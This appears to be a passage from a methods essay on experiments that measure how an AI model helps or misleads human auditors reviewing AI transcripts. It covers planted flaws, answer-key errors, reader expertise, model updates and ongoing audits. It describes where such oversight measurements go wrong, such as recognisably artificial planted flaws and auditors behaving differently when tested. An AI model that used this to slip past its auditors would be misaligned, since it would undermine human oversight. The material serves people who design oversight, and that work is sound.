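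Bad transcripts that the assistant misses are also the hardest to collect. Finding 300 that occur naturally would take about 150,000 ordinary transcripts. If the team plants the bad behaviour, it needs about 3,000 bad transcripts, since the assistant catches nine in ten. Having five people in each group read each missed transcript would reduce that to 600, but the result would then depend on only 60 missed cases.

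### What can bias the result

Oversampling errors shows people more of them than they would see at work. In the invented experiment, the assistant is right on only 79% of the cases. Aided people may notice this and trust it less than they normally would, which would make L look too small. The team can reduce this risk by not telling people the correct answers, and can check for it by comparing their responses to early and late errors. The team can also give a smaller group the natural mix of cases. A thousand judgements per group at 90% reliability would include about 100 errors, enough to reveal a large discrepancy.

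Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could mislead radiologists, so they encouraged trust by first showing them five examples in which the AI was right. Half of the study's 20 scans had a false AI finding. This is a good way to test whether people can be misled, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

**Mistakes in the answer key.** If a model from the assistant's family helped write the key, the two may share errors. The experiment then counts the assistant's mistakes as right answers and penalises people who correctly overrule it, so some of the harm looks like benefit. Unrelated mistakes in the key make some of the benefit look like harm. If the key and the assistant are both 98% accurate on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, half of the assistant's apparent errors are really mistakes in the key, and people who followed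 its good advice on those questions would seem to have been misled.

Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with at least 90% accurate labels, but that threshold is too low for measuring harm from a very reliable assistant. Experts who have not seen any model's answer should recheck every apparent error the team plans to use and a random sample of the rest. Planting flaws avoids much of this problem because the team knows where it put them.

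**Planted flaws that are too easy.** Airports have long tested security officers with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. Officers who rated images for Riz à Porta and colleagues thought that 34% looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

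*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared officers' scores on projected threats with their scores in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers found a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones, but those who did better on one tended to do better on the other. Planted flaws may therefore be better for comparing people or methods than for estimating how many real flaws they would catch. When measuring the crossover, the team should compare results on planted flaws with results on known natural ones. It can also ask people who took no part in the planting to guess which flaws are artificial, and replace those that are easy to recognise.

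The assistant's mistakes can be artificial too. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, researchers drew the "AI" marks on chest X-rays by hand, so that the simulated system caught 80% of problems and was right on 80% of healthy cases. Researchers can create as many errors this way as the experiment needs. But an error invented for a language model might come with a less convincing explanation than a real one, so saved output from the model is better when there is enough of it.

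A crossover measured with crowdworkers may be a poor guide to an expert's, because both G and L can be much larger for novices. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the AI's false findings as certainly not an aneurysm when they read the scans without AI, but 23% when they read with it. The most experienced readers did so for 63% both times. AI also raised the share of real aneurysms that the inexperienced readers found from 69% to 100%.

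Each level of experience had only three readers, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that measuring such a difference precisely takes about four times the sample needed for a single overall effect. A team with few auditors would do better to test them directly than to test hundreds of crowdworkers and try to adjust the result. Teams could also pool their experts. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* reports a trial that randomly split 61 readers from 53 medical centres into six groups, each of which read only 60 examinations.

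Unaided people improve as they learn the task, so an assistant that helps them at first can later make their results worse. Everyone should therefore complete some practice cases first, and the aided and unaided groups should work during the same period. Jain and colleagues ran a new unaided group in two of their three later rounds instead of relying on old results. They also counted only each person's first 28 or 42 answers, so fast workers would not dominate the averages.

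**Model updates.** A provider may change the model halfway through the experiment. The team can prevent this by using a fixed version or showing everyone saved advice, though saved advice can't replace a conversation. When a new version comes out, the team can run it on the same cases without participants, at little cost. If it gives the same advice on nearly all of them, the old G and L are probably still useful. If it makes new kinds of mistakes, people may respond to them differently, and the team needs new judgements on those cases.

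Participants who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, which would make L too small. Medical researchers often withhold some details from participants. Kim and colleagues did not tell readers about the study's design or the mix of cases, and the mammography readers didn't know that the set contained extra cancers. A safety team can tell its auditors that tests will occur and get their consent without saying which transcripts are tests. Placing test cases in the normal queue also reproduces the usual time pressure.

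### Checking after adoption

An experiment measures one version of the assistant with one group of people at one time. A team can detect later changes if it keeps planting flaws in ordinary work and has people do a small share of that work without the assistant.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million threat projections shown to 728 officers over four years at an airport that aimed to project threats onto 2.9% of bags. In the earlier periods, about 100 projections per officer in six months were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in officers' scores reflected real differences between them. That is adequate for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual.

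By the last six months, an officer needed 189 projections to reach 0.7, because average scores had risen and most officers were finding nearly everything. Officers may have become better at the job or just more familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. An audit team that keeps reusing the same planted flaws could likewise see its scores rise without getting better at finding new problems.

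The team has to add the planted flaws to the queue before the assistant processes it. Many should be flaws that the current version is known to miss, since these show whether people still find problems themselves. If the assistant catches 90% of planted flaws, a random set of 100 would include only about ten that it misses. The team should also include some good transcripts that the assistant wrongly flags, because people can over-rely on flags too.

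Small samples will reveal only large changes. If people catch 80 of 100 planted flaws, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the team would need about 290 planted flaws in each of the two periods it compares. A large team might collect that many in a month, while a small one might need a year.

Planted flaws also affect the work they measure. Airports use them partly to keep officers alert, since people miss more threats when threats are rare. A good score therefore shows how people perform when they are tested regularly, and they may do worse if the tests stop. Officers who report a threat also learn immediately whether it was projected, and Buser and colleagues warn that they may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected threat. This is one reason the researchers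 want airports to keep using covert tests. At the airport they studied, officers also had to examine the bag again after finding a projected threat. An auditor who finds a planted flaw should likewise re-examine the original transcript, which may also contain a real flaw.

The unaided share keeps the baseline current. It can show whether people are losing skills they no longer practise, or have improved so much that the assistant now holds them back. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 transcripts a month, 5% of them unaided, and plants flaws in 3%. The unaided share would contain only about 15 planted flaws a month, or 180 a year, which is enough to estimate the unaided hit rate to within about 7 percentage points. Planting flaws at a higher rate in the unaided share would speed this up, but people might look harder there because they would encounter flaws more often than in their other work.

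People may resist working without the assistant. In METR's second trial, programmers held back tasks, and one finished none of those assigned to the unaided condition. METR is considering fixed tasks and shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. An audit team can avoid some of these problems by having software choose the unaided transcripts after they enter the queue, so that auditors can't hold back the ones they would rather do with help. The team should schedule unaided work in short blocks and allow extra time for it. If auditors have to meet the same hourly target without the assistant, the unaided results will mostly measure how much rushing hurts their work.
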